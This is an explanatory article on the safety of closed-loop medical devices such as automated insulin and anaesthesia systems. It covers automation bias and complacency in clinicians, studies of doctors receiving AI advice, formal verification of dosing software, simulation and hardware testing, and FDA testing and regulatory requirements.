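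| Problem | What goes wrong | Example with a closed-loop anaesthesia machine |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The person believes the device without verifying it | The display shows deep anaesthesia, and the anaesthetist accepts this although the patient's heart rate and blood pressure are climbing |
| Complacency | The person monitors the device less often or less carefully | The anaesthetist does not look at the infusion rate for 20 minutes |
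| Loss of situational awareness | The person no longer knows the state of the patient or the device | The anaesthetist has to take over and does not know that the dose has doubled |
| Skill degradation | The person has lost practice in deciding and acting | The anaesthetist sees that the dose is wrong but is slow to work out a better one |

A remedy for one problem may not help with another. A louder alarm gets the attention of an anaesthetist who was looking elsewhere, but it doesn't help if the anaesthetist hears it, trusts the display more and silences it. An anaesthetist who has lost track of the dose can read it from a better display, but the display won't restore a lost ability to choose a new dose.

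Someone who watches closely can still lack situational awareness if they watch the wrong number. *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies* (Ljubenovic, Said and colleagues, 2022) attributes two-thirds of preventable complications in anaesthesia to inadequate situational awareness. That figure shows how much the problem matters, but it covers anaesthesia in general and doesn't measure how much automation adds to the problem.

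### How attention drifts away from a reliable machine

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and traced both largely to how people divide their attention. Researchers had previously treated the two as separate subjects.

People who supervise an automated device while doing other work by hand usually take attention away from the device, because it seems to need it least. Each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile, so they check less, find fewer of the device's errors and trust it more as a result. Even someone looking at the display may not notice an abnormal value if they expect a normal one.

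The resulting mistakes are either errors of omission, in which the person does nothing because the device gave no warning, or errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice. A closed-loop device mostly leads to errors of omission, because it acts without waiting for approval.

People supervising automation tend to become complacent when manual tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found this complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Constant reliability also encourages it, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers noticed about a third of the system's misses when its reliability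 stayed constant, and about four in five when it kept changing. Those who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all of the misses.

Anaesthetists and intensive-care nurses always have other tasks, and manufacturers work to make their devices consistently reliable. Both conditions for complacency are therefore normal in a hospital.

A more reliable device is still safer overall, but harm falls proportionally less than errors do. Suppose a device makes 10 errors in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 80% of them, so 2 harm the patient. A better device makes 1 error in 1,000 hours, but its supervisor has relaxed and catches only 30%, so an average of 0.7 harm the patient. The error rate is ten times lower, but the rate of harm is only about three times lower. A manufacturer who assumed supervisors would still catch 80% would predict 0.2 harmful errors, which is too low by a factor of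 3.5.

Checking less often is sometimes reasonable, however. If a device develops a fault once in 1,000 hours and a glance takes ten seconds, someone who looks every five minutes spends 33 hours on 12,000 glances to find one fault. Looking every half hour would take under six hours and raise the average delay in noticing a fault from 2.5 minutes to 15. A 15-minute delay hardly matters when an insulin tube is blocked, but when a ventilator stops giving breaths, only an alarm can protect the patient, because even five-minute checks would come too late.

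### Masking

Even an attentive supervisor can miss a patient's decline, because a closed-loop device can also hide it by keeping a vital sign stable. This is called masking, and the earlier example of internal bleeding is one case.

FDA points out that staff lose a second warning as well as the pressure alarm, because they no longer have to raise the dose by hand. A nurse who has turned up an infusion three times in an hour knows that the patient is getting worse, even without an alarm.

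A simplified example shows how long masking can delay detection. A patient receives 5 mL an hour of a vasopressor, each extra mL an hour raises blood pressure by 1 mmHg, and an alarm sounds if the pressure falls to 65 mmHg. The patient then starts to bleed, which lowers the pressure by 0.25 mmHg a minute.

- With a fixed infusion rate, the pressure falls from 70 to 65 and the alarm sounds after 20 minutes.
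- With a controller that can go up to 20 mL an hour, the pressure stays at 70 for 60 minutes. The controller then reaches its maximum, and the alarm sounds 20 minutes later, 80 minutes after the bleeding began.
- With the same controller and an additional alarm for a doubled dose, the alarm sounds when the rate reaches 10 mL an hour, which again takes 20 minutes.

The late alarm is also worse because, by the time it sounds, the patient has lost the equivalent of 20 mmHg and the controller cannot compensate any further.

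Oxygen therapy has the same problem. A patient whose saturation is 94% on 30% oxygen is in a very different condition from one who needs 80% oxygen to reach 94%, but the saturation alarm responds the same way to both. Dividing saturation by the oxygen fraction gives 313 for the first patient and about 118 for the second. Similarly, an infection may raise a patient's daily insulin requirement from 40 to 60 units while glucose stays in range, so the change appears only in the daily insulin total.

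Someone could watch the blood pressure for the whole hour and see nothing unusual, so vigilance alone cannot solve this problem. An alarm on the dose would restore the lost warning, though it would sometimes go off when the dose rises for a harmless reason.

### Experiments with closed-loop devices

The most direct test would be to have clinicians supervise a closed-loop device, introduce a fault without telling them, and record how many notice it and how long they take. No such experiment seems to have been published for anaesthesia, ventilation, fluids or insulin, though one may exist.

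In a 2011 simulation study, *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues asked 20 anaesthesia residents and faculty members to manage a simulated patient who lost 2 litres of blood in 20 minutes. The same people repeated the case a week later, but this time a closed-loop system secretly controlled the fluids. The simulator ignored the fluids that the clinicians gave and used only their vasopressor doses.

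The closed-loop system intervened earlier than the clinicians had on their own. The team was testing the controller and introduced no fault, so the experiment gives no detection rate. A researcher could measure detection by repeating the second session with the hidden controller giving too little fluid, and timing how long each clinician took to realise that the patient was not responding as expected.

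Such an experiment would need more than 20 people to support a strong claim. Even if all 20 noticed the fault, as many as 14% of clinicians could still miss it, because at that miss rate all 20 would notice it about one time in 20.

Some evidence also comes from real operations. In *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy*, the system proposed each dose of fluid during abdominal surgery, and the anaesthetist accepted or refused it. The team expected anaesthetists to accept more than 95% of the proposals for at least 17 of the first 19 patients. Acceptance was lower for 8 of the 19, so the team stopped enrolling patients. Overall, the anaesthetists accepted 80% of the proposals.

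These anaesthetists were not passive, since they refused one proposal in five. It is unclear whether they were right to refuse, because the system may have proposed too much fluid, or they may have turned down good proposals out of habit. The pilot study also required approval for every dose, so it provides little evidence about people who have nothing to do unless something fails.

### Sepsis advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

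Studies of AI that advises doctors provide stronger evidence, because researchers can deliberately give a doctor a wrong recommendation and observe the response. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse.

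For each patient, the doctor examined the data and chose a dose of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctor could revise the dose and then had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. That last question makes the study more relevant to closed-loop devices than most research on advice.

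The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (letting through about 13 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The study's summary says doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation. Counting these cases as safe assumes that the colleague is available and gets it right. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so they would be more affected if nobody else was on duty.

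The experimenter playing the nurse also used up to three scripted remarks to try to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Only 2 of the 38 doctors changed their minds.

These results are encouraging evidence against the idea that doctors simply do what a computer tells them, but the conditions favoured detection. The doctors had one patient at a time, no time pressure and no competing task, and the cockpit volunteers also did well under those conditions. The doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice. The errors were large, and one recommendation in three was unsafe, which is often enough to keep anyone alert.

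Doctors in the simulation also stopped safe recommendations. If they responded the same way to 1,000 recommendations from an AI system, 10 of them unsafe, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones, so only about 3% of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose. Not all of the 287 would be mistakes, because doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis and a safe recommendation isn't always the best choice. But if the system's advice were better than the doctors' own judgement, stopping so many safe recommendations would remove much of its benefit.

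### Wrong readings and wrong diagnoses

Doctors do worse when the wrong advice looks plausible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
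|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the same images alone. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate, which could explain some of the difference. Choosing between neighbouring ratings can be a matter of judgement, so a wrong rating is easier to accept than a tenfold dose proposed by a machine.

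When a language model gives a wrong answer, it also gives a persuasive written argument for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups, and all of them worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group's average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors.

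Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused the drop. However, the trial was small, and the doctors worked on paper cases instead of treating patients. The errors also appeared in half of the cases, far more often than a hospital would accept from any product. This could have made the doctors suspicious, in which case each error would be more likely to mislead them if errors were rarer.

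None of these experiments measures supervision of a closed-loop device. A doctor who receives advice has to decide whether to follow it, but an automatic device acts without waiting for a decision, so its supervisor has to choose when to check it. Supervisors of closed-loop devices therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors than doctors did in the advisory studies, especially when the error is of plausible size, such as a dose based on a glucose reading that is 70 mg/dL too high.

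### Loss of skill

Loss of skill takes longer to appear than a missed alarm, and researchers have measured it less often. The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. They studied 795 from the three months before and 648 from the three months after, when doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

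All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. Patients were not randomly assigned, and after the change, doctors may have used AI for those more likely to have adenomas. Workload or staffing may also have changed at the same time. A comparison with centres that never introduced AI would have helped, because a similar fall there would have pointed to another cause.

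Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma after thousands of examinations. They may instead have become used to waiting for the computer to mark a spot and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder at the start of each examination might correct that lapse of attention, while lost skill would take retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the same doctors to find adenomas in recorded videos before and after they start to use AI, telling them each time that they will have no AI help.

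The evidence for insulin systems so far consists of opinions. Clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* worried that users would lose familiarity with the basic skills they need for daily injections. One physician pointed out that when something goes wrong, users have to make decisions and perhaps return to older technology or none.

Staff interviewed for *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need to Support People* said that users contacted the clinic less often because their glucose stayed steadier. Staff therefore had fewer chances to reinforce the skills users need after a device failure, such as adjusting basal rates and meal ratios. These staff had worked on a trial with newly diagnosed people, who may never have learned those skills because the device had made the decisions almost from the start.

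### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

If a device shows why it chose a dose, the supervisor should in theory be able to spot faulty reasoning. The sepsis simulation tested this by showing four explanations next to each recommendation: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three most influential training examples.

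Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times with unsafe advice and 704 times with safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that chance could explain. They also did not return to the monitor or the patient's chart more often after an unsafe recommendation.

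The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but those who rated an explanation highly did not look at it more. A manufacturer relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the explanations worked. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it showed all four explanations at once, so its results don't show whether one of them would have helped alone. Doctors can also recognize that an extreme dose is wrong without an explanation.

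A larger trial used errors that were harder to see. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 457 American clinicians to AI advice with or without explanations. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which should have revealed that it was using irrelevant features.

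Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. Good advice raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that explanations reduced the harm from biased advice.

The type of explanation may affect whether people catch errors. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, supports explanations that readers can check against the image. Looking at the image again can help a reader catch an error, but the reader may still agree with a wrong answer. A closed-loop device could similarly show the sensor reading behind each large dose next to the time of the last blood test.

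Showing people how confident a model is has had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict incomes with the help of a model. When people could see the model's confidence, they relied on it more when it was more likely to be right. Their final predictions did not become more accurate, partly because they had little knowledge that the model lacked. Clinicians often have such knowledge, so the result may not apply to them.

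Marking decisions as uncertain can also draw a supervisor's attention away from errors that aren't marked. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and marks 100 as uncertain, including 6 of the errors. A supervisor who reviews all 100 can catch those 6, but will probably pay less attention to the other 4 than if nothing had been marked, because the controller appears confident in them. A drifting glucose sensor would produce unmarked errors like these.

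### Training on failures

The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias and failed alarms in practice sessions, so that they learn to think critically and respond. Research partly supports this. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained volunteers to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Some volunteers encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had encountered its errors later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but it was less clear whether they followed fewer wrong ones.

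Verbal warnings appear to do little to prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The doctors in the language-model trial had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because all of them were trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

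An instructor could have trainees supervise a closed-loop device on a simulated patient for an hour of normal operation, then make the sensor drift. An obvious failure in the first minute would teach much less, because the trainees would not have had time to become complacent. How long the benefit of this training lasts is unknown, and much of it may be gone after a year without a real failure.

### Forced checks

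A forced check requires people to think before they can accept what the machine proposes. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several versions with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion with an explanation, and this reduction was greater among people who enjoy demanding mental tasks. Those given forced checks liked the system less.

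The sepsis simulation included a similar check, since every doctor had to name a dose before seeing the recommendation. This may partly explain why they stopped so many unsafe recommendations. There was no comparison group without the check, so the size of its effect is unknown.

An insulin system that acts every five minutes cannot have a person decide each time, but it can require an occasional independent measurement. If it required a blood test every 12 hours and the sensor started to drift at a random moment, the test would reveal the error after 6 hours on average. That is too slow to prevent a single night of low glucose, but it would stop the error from lasting for days. The device could also require a test when it has given an unusually large amount of insulin, since a false high reading would do the most harm then.

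A check helps only if it brings in new information. A button labelled "I have reviewed the patient" would record a review whether or not one took place. A request to enter the blood glucose reading from a separate meter is harder to satisfy without looking at the meter.

When a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise a danger and step in, FDA asks the manufacturer for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. It adds that simulated use may not be realistic enough to reveal errors related to automation.

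### Planned manual practice

Returning control to the person from time to time can counter complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this effect as well established and reproduces it in a computer model of how people monitor automation. The underlying experiments used laboratory tasks to measure how well people noticed failures after a period of manual work. They did not test whether practice preserves a clinical skill over several years.

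Manual practice temporarily worsens treatment when the device controls it better than the person does. Suppose a patient's glucose is in range 75% of the time with automatic control and 60% without it. One manual day a month would lower the monthly average by 0.5 percentage points, a small loss if it keeps the patient able to cope with a failed pump. The same exercise could be dangerous for a child, or for someone who cannot feel when their glucose is low. They could practise on a simulator instead, or decide what dose they would give and compare it with the device's dose.

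An anaesthetist could manage some routine operations by hand, with the automatic mode still available. But switching to manual control during heavy bleeding adds work when the staff have the least attention to spare.

A person who has never controlled the treatment by hand needs teaching before practice can help. The interview study with trial staff recommends a stepwise education package that includes how to manage glucose safely when the device fails. It makes sense to teach newly diagnosed patients manual control before they start automatic control, while they still have to make the decisions themselves.

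## Verification before use

A manufacturer can prove that a pump never delivers more than 3 units above basal in any three hours without knowing anything about the patient. This guarantee depends only on code and hardware, so it holds for any controller, including a faulty one. A guarantee that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL also depends on how the patient's body responds to insulin, so a manufacturer can prove it only for a mathematical model of the patient and then needs evidence that real patients resemble the model.

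Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, prove a theorem that contains a claim of each kind. Their insulin controller computes

infusion rate = maximum rate × Ψ

where Ψ is always between 0 and 1. The rate therefore cannot exceed the maximum (8.64 units an hour in their tests), however badly the controller misjudges the patient. The theorem's other claim is that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Proving it took a patient model with three equations, limits on how much patients and meals can vary, and six further conditions. When the team ran the controller on a more detailed model with three meals a day, glucose was above 180 for 6.6% of the time.

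### Proving what the software does

Suppose a safety filter enforces the 3-unit limit with one line of code:

dose = min(requested dose, 3 − extra insulin delivered in the past three hours)

In Hoare logic, the engineer states what is true before the code runs and proves what must be true afterwards. If the requested dose fits within the remaining allowance, the total stays at or below 3 units, and if it doesn't fit, the filter reduces it so that the total is exactly 3. The limit holds for every three-hour period because the check at the last dose in that period covered the whole period. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose the requested dose.

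Trying to prove a property can also expose mistakes that testers might not think to look for. If a user lowers the limit from 3 units to 2 after the pump has delivered 2.5, the formula produces a dose of −0.5 units, and no one knows how the pump will respond to a negative dose. An engineer who tries to prove that the dose is never negative will find that the proof fails.

In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) describe an automated insulin system whose dosing path they verified with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. They found the core algorithms correct but discovered nine bugs in apparently less critical parts that interacted with those algorithms, such as user settings.

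Simple code makes this kind of verification practical. Venugopalan and colleagues counted 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches in the main dosing function of OpenAPS, while their own version has 25 lines. Their proof covers the Dafny version, but their app runs in Swift, so they translated the corrected code back by hand. They relied on line-by-line translation and tests of each function to catch copying errors.

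Model checking uses software to explore every state that a model of the device can reach. It suits pacemakers and infusion pumps, whose software consists largely of timers and modes, and researchers have applied it to models of both. A typical property to check for a pump is that once someone presses stop, the motor does not run until someone presses start. The difficulty is the number of states. Twenty on-off variables have over a million combinations, and each additional variable doubles the total.

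A pacemaker can stay within its rate limit and still harm the patient. Suppose a model checker confirms that the pacemaker never paces faster than 120 beats a minute. In some patients, a paced beat in the lower chambers of the heart travels back to the upper chambers. The pacemaker senses it as a natural beat and paces again, and this cycle can keep the heart racing at up to 120 beats a minute while the patient rests. To find this fault, engineers have to include the heart in the model.

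Proofs about software also rest on assumptions about the machine that runs it. The Therac-25 skipped its safety check because a counter returned to zero after 256 steps. A proof that treated the counter as an ordinary whole number would have missed the error. The 3-unit proof assumes that the pump delivers what the software orders and that the dose record survives a restart. Engineers have to test both assumptions on the hardware.

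### Proving that glucose stays in range

Singh and colleagues examine the edges of the safe range in their proof. If glucose always moves back inward when it reaches an edge, it can never leave.

At the lower edge, the controller has stopped asking for insulin, but some of the insulin already delivered is still acting. In their model, glucose then drifts back towards a basal level, here 80 mg/dL. At 70 mg/dL, the upward drift has to be stronger than the remaining insulin:

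0.028 × (80 − 70) > remaining insulin action × 70

Across the population, glucose returns to its basal level at an average rate of 0.028 per minute. The remaining insulin action therefore has to be below 0.004 per minute, or glucose keeps falling.

The theorem assumes that outside disturbances only add glucose, as meals do, so it does not cover a patient who goes for a run. It also assumes that errors in the controller's estimates never exceed three standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them would be larger, which is nearly one a day at 288 readings per day. A drifting sensor could keep errors above the bound for hours.

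In 300 simulations with the three-equation model, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time, even when patients' characteristics varied by up to 30% and meals came at unexpected times. On a more detailed simulator, with 13 variables and six virtual patients, time in range was 99.65% without meals and 93.4% with them. Control was still good, and glucose never fell below 70, but the theorem predicts 100% time in range, so its upper bound on glucose did not hold on the more detailed simulator.

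Some researchers calculate the probability that a controller is safe instead of trying to guarantee its safety. *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) describes software that designs PID insulin controllers for a nine-variable patient model and gives a 99% confidence interval for the probability that each one is safe. A probability is more suitable than an absolute guarantee when meals are random, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in the calculation, not the possibility that the model is wrong.

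A failed proof can also reveal the scenario in which the controller goes wrong. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) gives the example of a designer who responds by reducing the maximum insulin the controller may deliver. The designer then has to check for high glucose as well.

Software can also check some of the assumptions during use. Venugopalan and colleagues' system compares the change in glucose with the change it calculated from the insulin delivered. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the system stops insulin delivery. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual mode. This check could detect exercise or a patient who is unusually sensitive to insulin. Like other comparisons with a forecast, it would miss a sensor that constantly reads 70 mg/dL too high.

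### The conditions that FDA wants tested

In its closed-loop guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to show that a device meets its specifications in both normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions. The table gives illustrative examples for an insulin system.

| What FDA recommends testing | Example |
|---|---|
| Worst-case patients | A patient three times as sensitive to insulin as average |
| Changes within one patient | Insulin needs that double during an infection |
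| Sensor noise and dropout | No readings for 20 minutes while glucose is falling |
| Actuator failure and extreme delivery rates | A blocked tube while the controller orders its maximum dose |
| Changes in other treatments | A steroid that raises glucose |
| Adjustable settings | The lowest glucose target with the shortest insulin duration |
| Takeover | A user who has to respond when automatic control stops |

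The guidance suggests analyzing all combinations of the adjustable settings. Five settings with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. Testing each combination on 100 patients for a day would take 10 million patient-days, which is impossible in people. If a computer simulates one patient-day per second, 1,000 processors can finish in under three hours.

Two settings that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together, such as an insulin duration slightly too short and a correction factor slightly too low. Tests that change one setting at a time could miss the combined effect.

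### Virtual patients

A virtual patient is a set of equations whose parameters represent one person's traits, such as how quickly they absorb insulin. The best-known virtual patients are the adults, adolescents and children in a type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008, the FDA accepted this simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers, which let developers go straight from simulation to small human trials.

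Simulation is particularly useful for testing dangerous conditions, because nobody is harmed when a virtual patient's glucose falls to 20 mg/dL. One of the controllers that Singh and colleagues compared with their own kept a standard virtual patient in range 96.3% of the time. Tripling the patient's insulin sensitivity revealed a problem that tests on average patients would have missed. Time in range with that controller fell to 64.1%, and glucose was below 70 mg/dL for over a third of the time.

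Developers can also simulate equipment faults. Zhou and Ren (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, describe a simulator that injects faults modelled on recalls and adverse events reported to the FDA. They first used it to reproduce the glucose patterns of real patients from a six-month trial. In the simulator, the OpenAPS algorithm kept glucose in a safe range 93.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the patients in the trial. That difference may come partly from a better algorithm and partly from illness, missed doses and other parts of life that the simulator leaves out.

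FDA therefore recommends checking the virtual patients themselves by comparing the model's predictions with data that developers did not use to build it, and by examining how uncertain parameters affect the results. It also notes that the model used to test a controller will generally differ from the one used to design it. Otherwise, both could contain the same mistake, such as simulated insulin that acts too quickly, and testing would not reveal it.

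### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real device treats a simulated patient. For example, an insulin pump might deliver insulin onto a precise scale while a computer calculates the patient's glucose from the measured amount and sends it to the device as a sensor signal. Engineers can then disconnect the sensor, block the tube or jam the radio link and see what the device does.

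Testing with real devices reveals faults that a purely virtual test cannot show unless someone has programmed them in. For example, a simulation without a battery model could run for years without revealing that the Tandem app drained the pump's battery, while a test with a real phone and pump might reveal it within days.

Real pumps also can't always deliver small doses exactly. If a pump delivers only in steps of 0.05 units and the controller commands 0.083, the pump has to deliver 0.05 or 0.10, an error of about 40% or 20%. These errors can average out over an hour, but the controller sets a new dose every five minutes, and FDA recommends demonstrating the pump's accuracy over periods no longer than that interval.

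The test equipment can distort the results. Ordinary insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, so 0.05 units weighs only about half a milligram. A slow or imprecise scale could therefore make a good controller look unstable. The FDA asks manufacturers to measure the equipment's accuracy and delays and account for them.

Hardware tests are also slow because they run in real time. With 100 test benches, the 10 million patient-days above would take 274 years. Manufacturers therefore need to use simulation to find the most dangerous cases and then repeat those on the hardware.

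Some useful hardware tests need no patient model. Venugopalan and colleagues attached an insulin pump to a stuffed animal and altered the pump's driver, the software that translates doses into pump commands, so that it added, dropped and changed commands. Their safety software detected every manipulation. It also raised no false alarms during a week when one person used the unaltered driver.

### Animal studies

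An animal study can show effects that nobody has written into a simulator, such as how bleeding, anaesthesia and vasopressors interact. FDA recommends animal studies for questions that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot answer, and it is willing to consider non-animal alternatives.

The main weakness of animal studies is that animals differ from patients. A group of young, healthy pigs varies much less than the patients in an intensive-care unit, who may be old, have heart disease and receive ten other drugs. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain why the chosen animal is a suitable stand-in and how its variability differs from that of people.

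The animal groups are also usually small. If a controller treats eight animals without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Such a study can detect a serious design error but provides little evidence about rare events.

### Clinical trials and rare events

Before a device is released, clinical trials provide the only direct evidence of how it affects patients. A trial with 100 people can measure average time in range quite well, because every participant contributes thousands of glucose readings. Detecting rare harms, such as a fatal overdose, requires far more people.

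If serious events occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in T patient-years is

P(no events) = e^(−rate × T)

If no events occur in T patient-years, the upper 95% bound on the event rate is about 3/T, the rate at which the probability of seeing no events is 5%. With no events in 3,000 patient-years, the true rate could therefore still be about one per 1,000 patient-years, or up to 1,000 events a year if a million people used the device.

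A trial of 100 people for six months provides only 50 patient-years, so even if no events occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is 6 per 100 patient-years. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per 10,000 patient-years, a manufacturer would need 30,000 patient-years without an event.

A million simulated patient-years without a failure show that the failure rate in the simulator is very low, but they cannot reveal a cause of harm that the simulator does not model. Trial participants may also differ from later users, because they usually receive different training and closer supervision.

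### Testing whether users can take over

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA generally recommends that user tests, such as tests of manual takeover, include at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Children and adults count as separate groups, as do professionals and lay users. An insulin system operated by adults, adolescents and the parents of young children might therefore need 45 participants.

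A test with 15 participants can miss a dangerous error. If a share p of users would make the error, the probability that none of n participants makes it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error that 10% of users would make, this is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that 15 people all avoid it | Chance that 30 people all avoid it | Chance that 100 people all avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
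| 1% | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 46% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 4% | Below 0.01% |
| 25% | 1% | 0.02% | Practically zero |

FDA's recommendation draws on a 2003 study of 60 software users, in which random groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems and never fewer than 90%. These figures are consistent with the table, because a group can find most problems and still miss the rare ones. FDA warns that nobody knows in advance how likely users are to encounter each problem.

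FDA intends the test to show why people make mistakes, not to measure an error rate, so observers watch participants and then interview them about every error and near miss. Israelski, in *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, writes that manufacturers had tried to meet numerical targets without explaining the failures they observed. With a 90% target, a product passes if 14 of 15 people succeed, but the one failure may reveal a confusing button that could eventually kill someone.

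This is a good reason to investigate every failure, but it leaves the probability of a successful takeover unknown. If all 15 participants take over correctly, as many as 18% of users could still fail. Lowering that bound to 1% would require 299 participants, all of whom succeed. Israelski estimates that studies with the statistical strength of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants, which he considers a burden for manufacturers. A study that large may still be justified for a single task, such as restoring a patient's breathing, when no technical safeguard can replace it.

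The conditions of the test matter as much as its size. According to FDA, participants should receive the same training as real users and then wait between an hour and several days before the test, because people forget. A real sensor failure may come a year after training. The test should record times only when speed affects the patient, as it does in a takeover, which must be completed within a time budget.

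If test participants make a serious error, FDA wants new test data from the manufacturer showing that its fix works. Adding a warning to the manual or planning more training is not enough on its own.

### How FDA regulates insulin controllers

In July 2019, Tandem asked FDA to classify Control-IQ, its software for automatic insulin dosing. FDA agreed that December and created a new device type, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the resulting regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356.

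The regulation places these controllers in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Later manufacturers can use the 510(k) route, in which they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They also have to meet binding requirements called special controls. FDA lists the risks that these controls address and the evidence for each, including:

| Risk | Main evidence or safeguard that FDA lists |
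|---|---|
| Inappropriate insulin delivery | Clinical data, software testing, user training and labelling |
| Different performance in children | Clinical data from children, with warnings in the labelling |
| Hidden software flaws | Software testing and checks of the risk controls and communication |
| Lost communication | Tests of the risk controls and of communication with connected devices |
| Incorrect operation | Human-factors testing, training and labelling |

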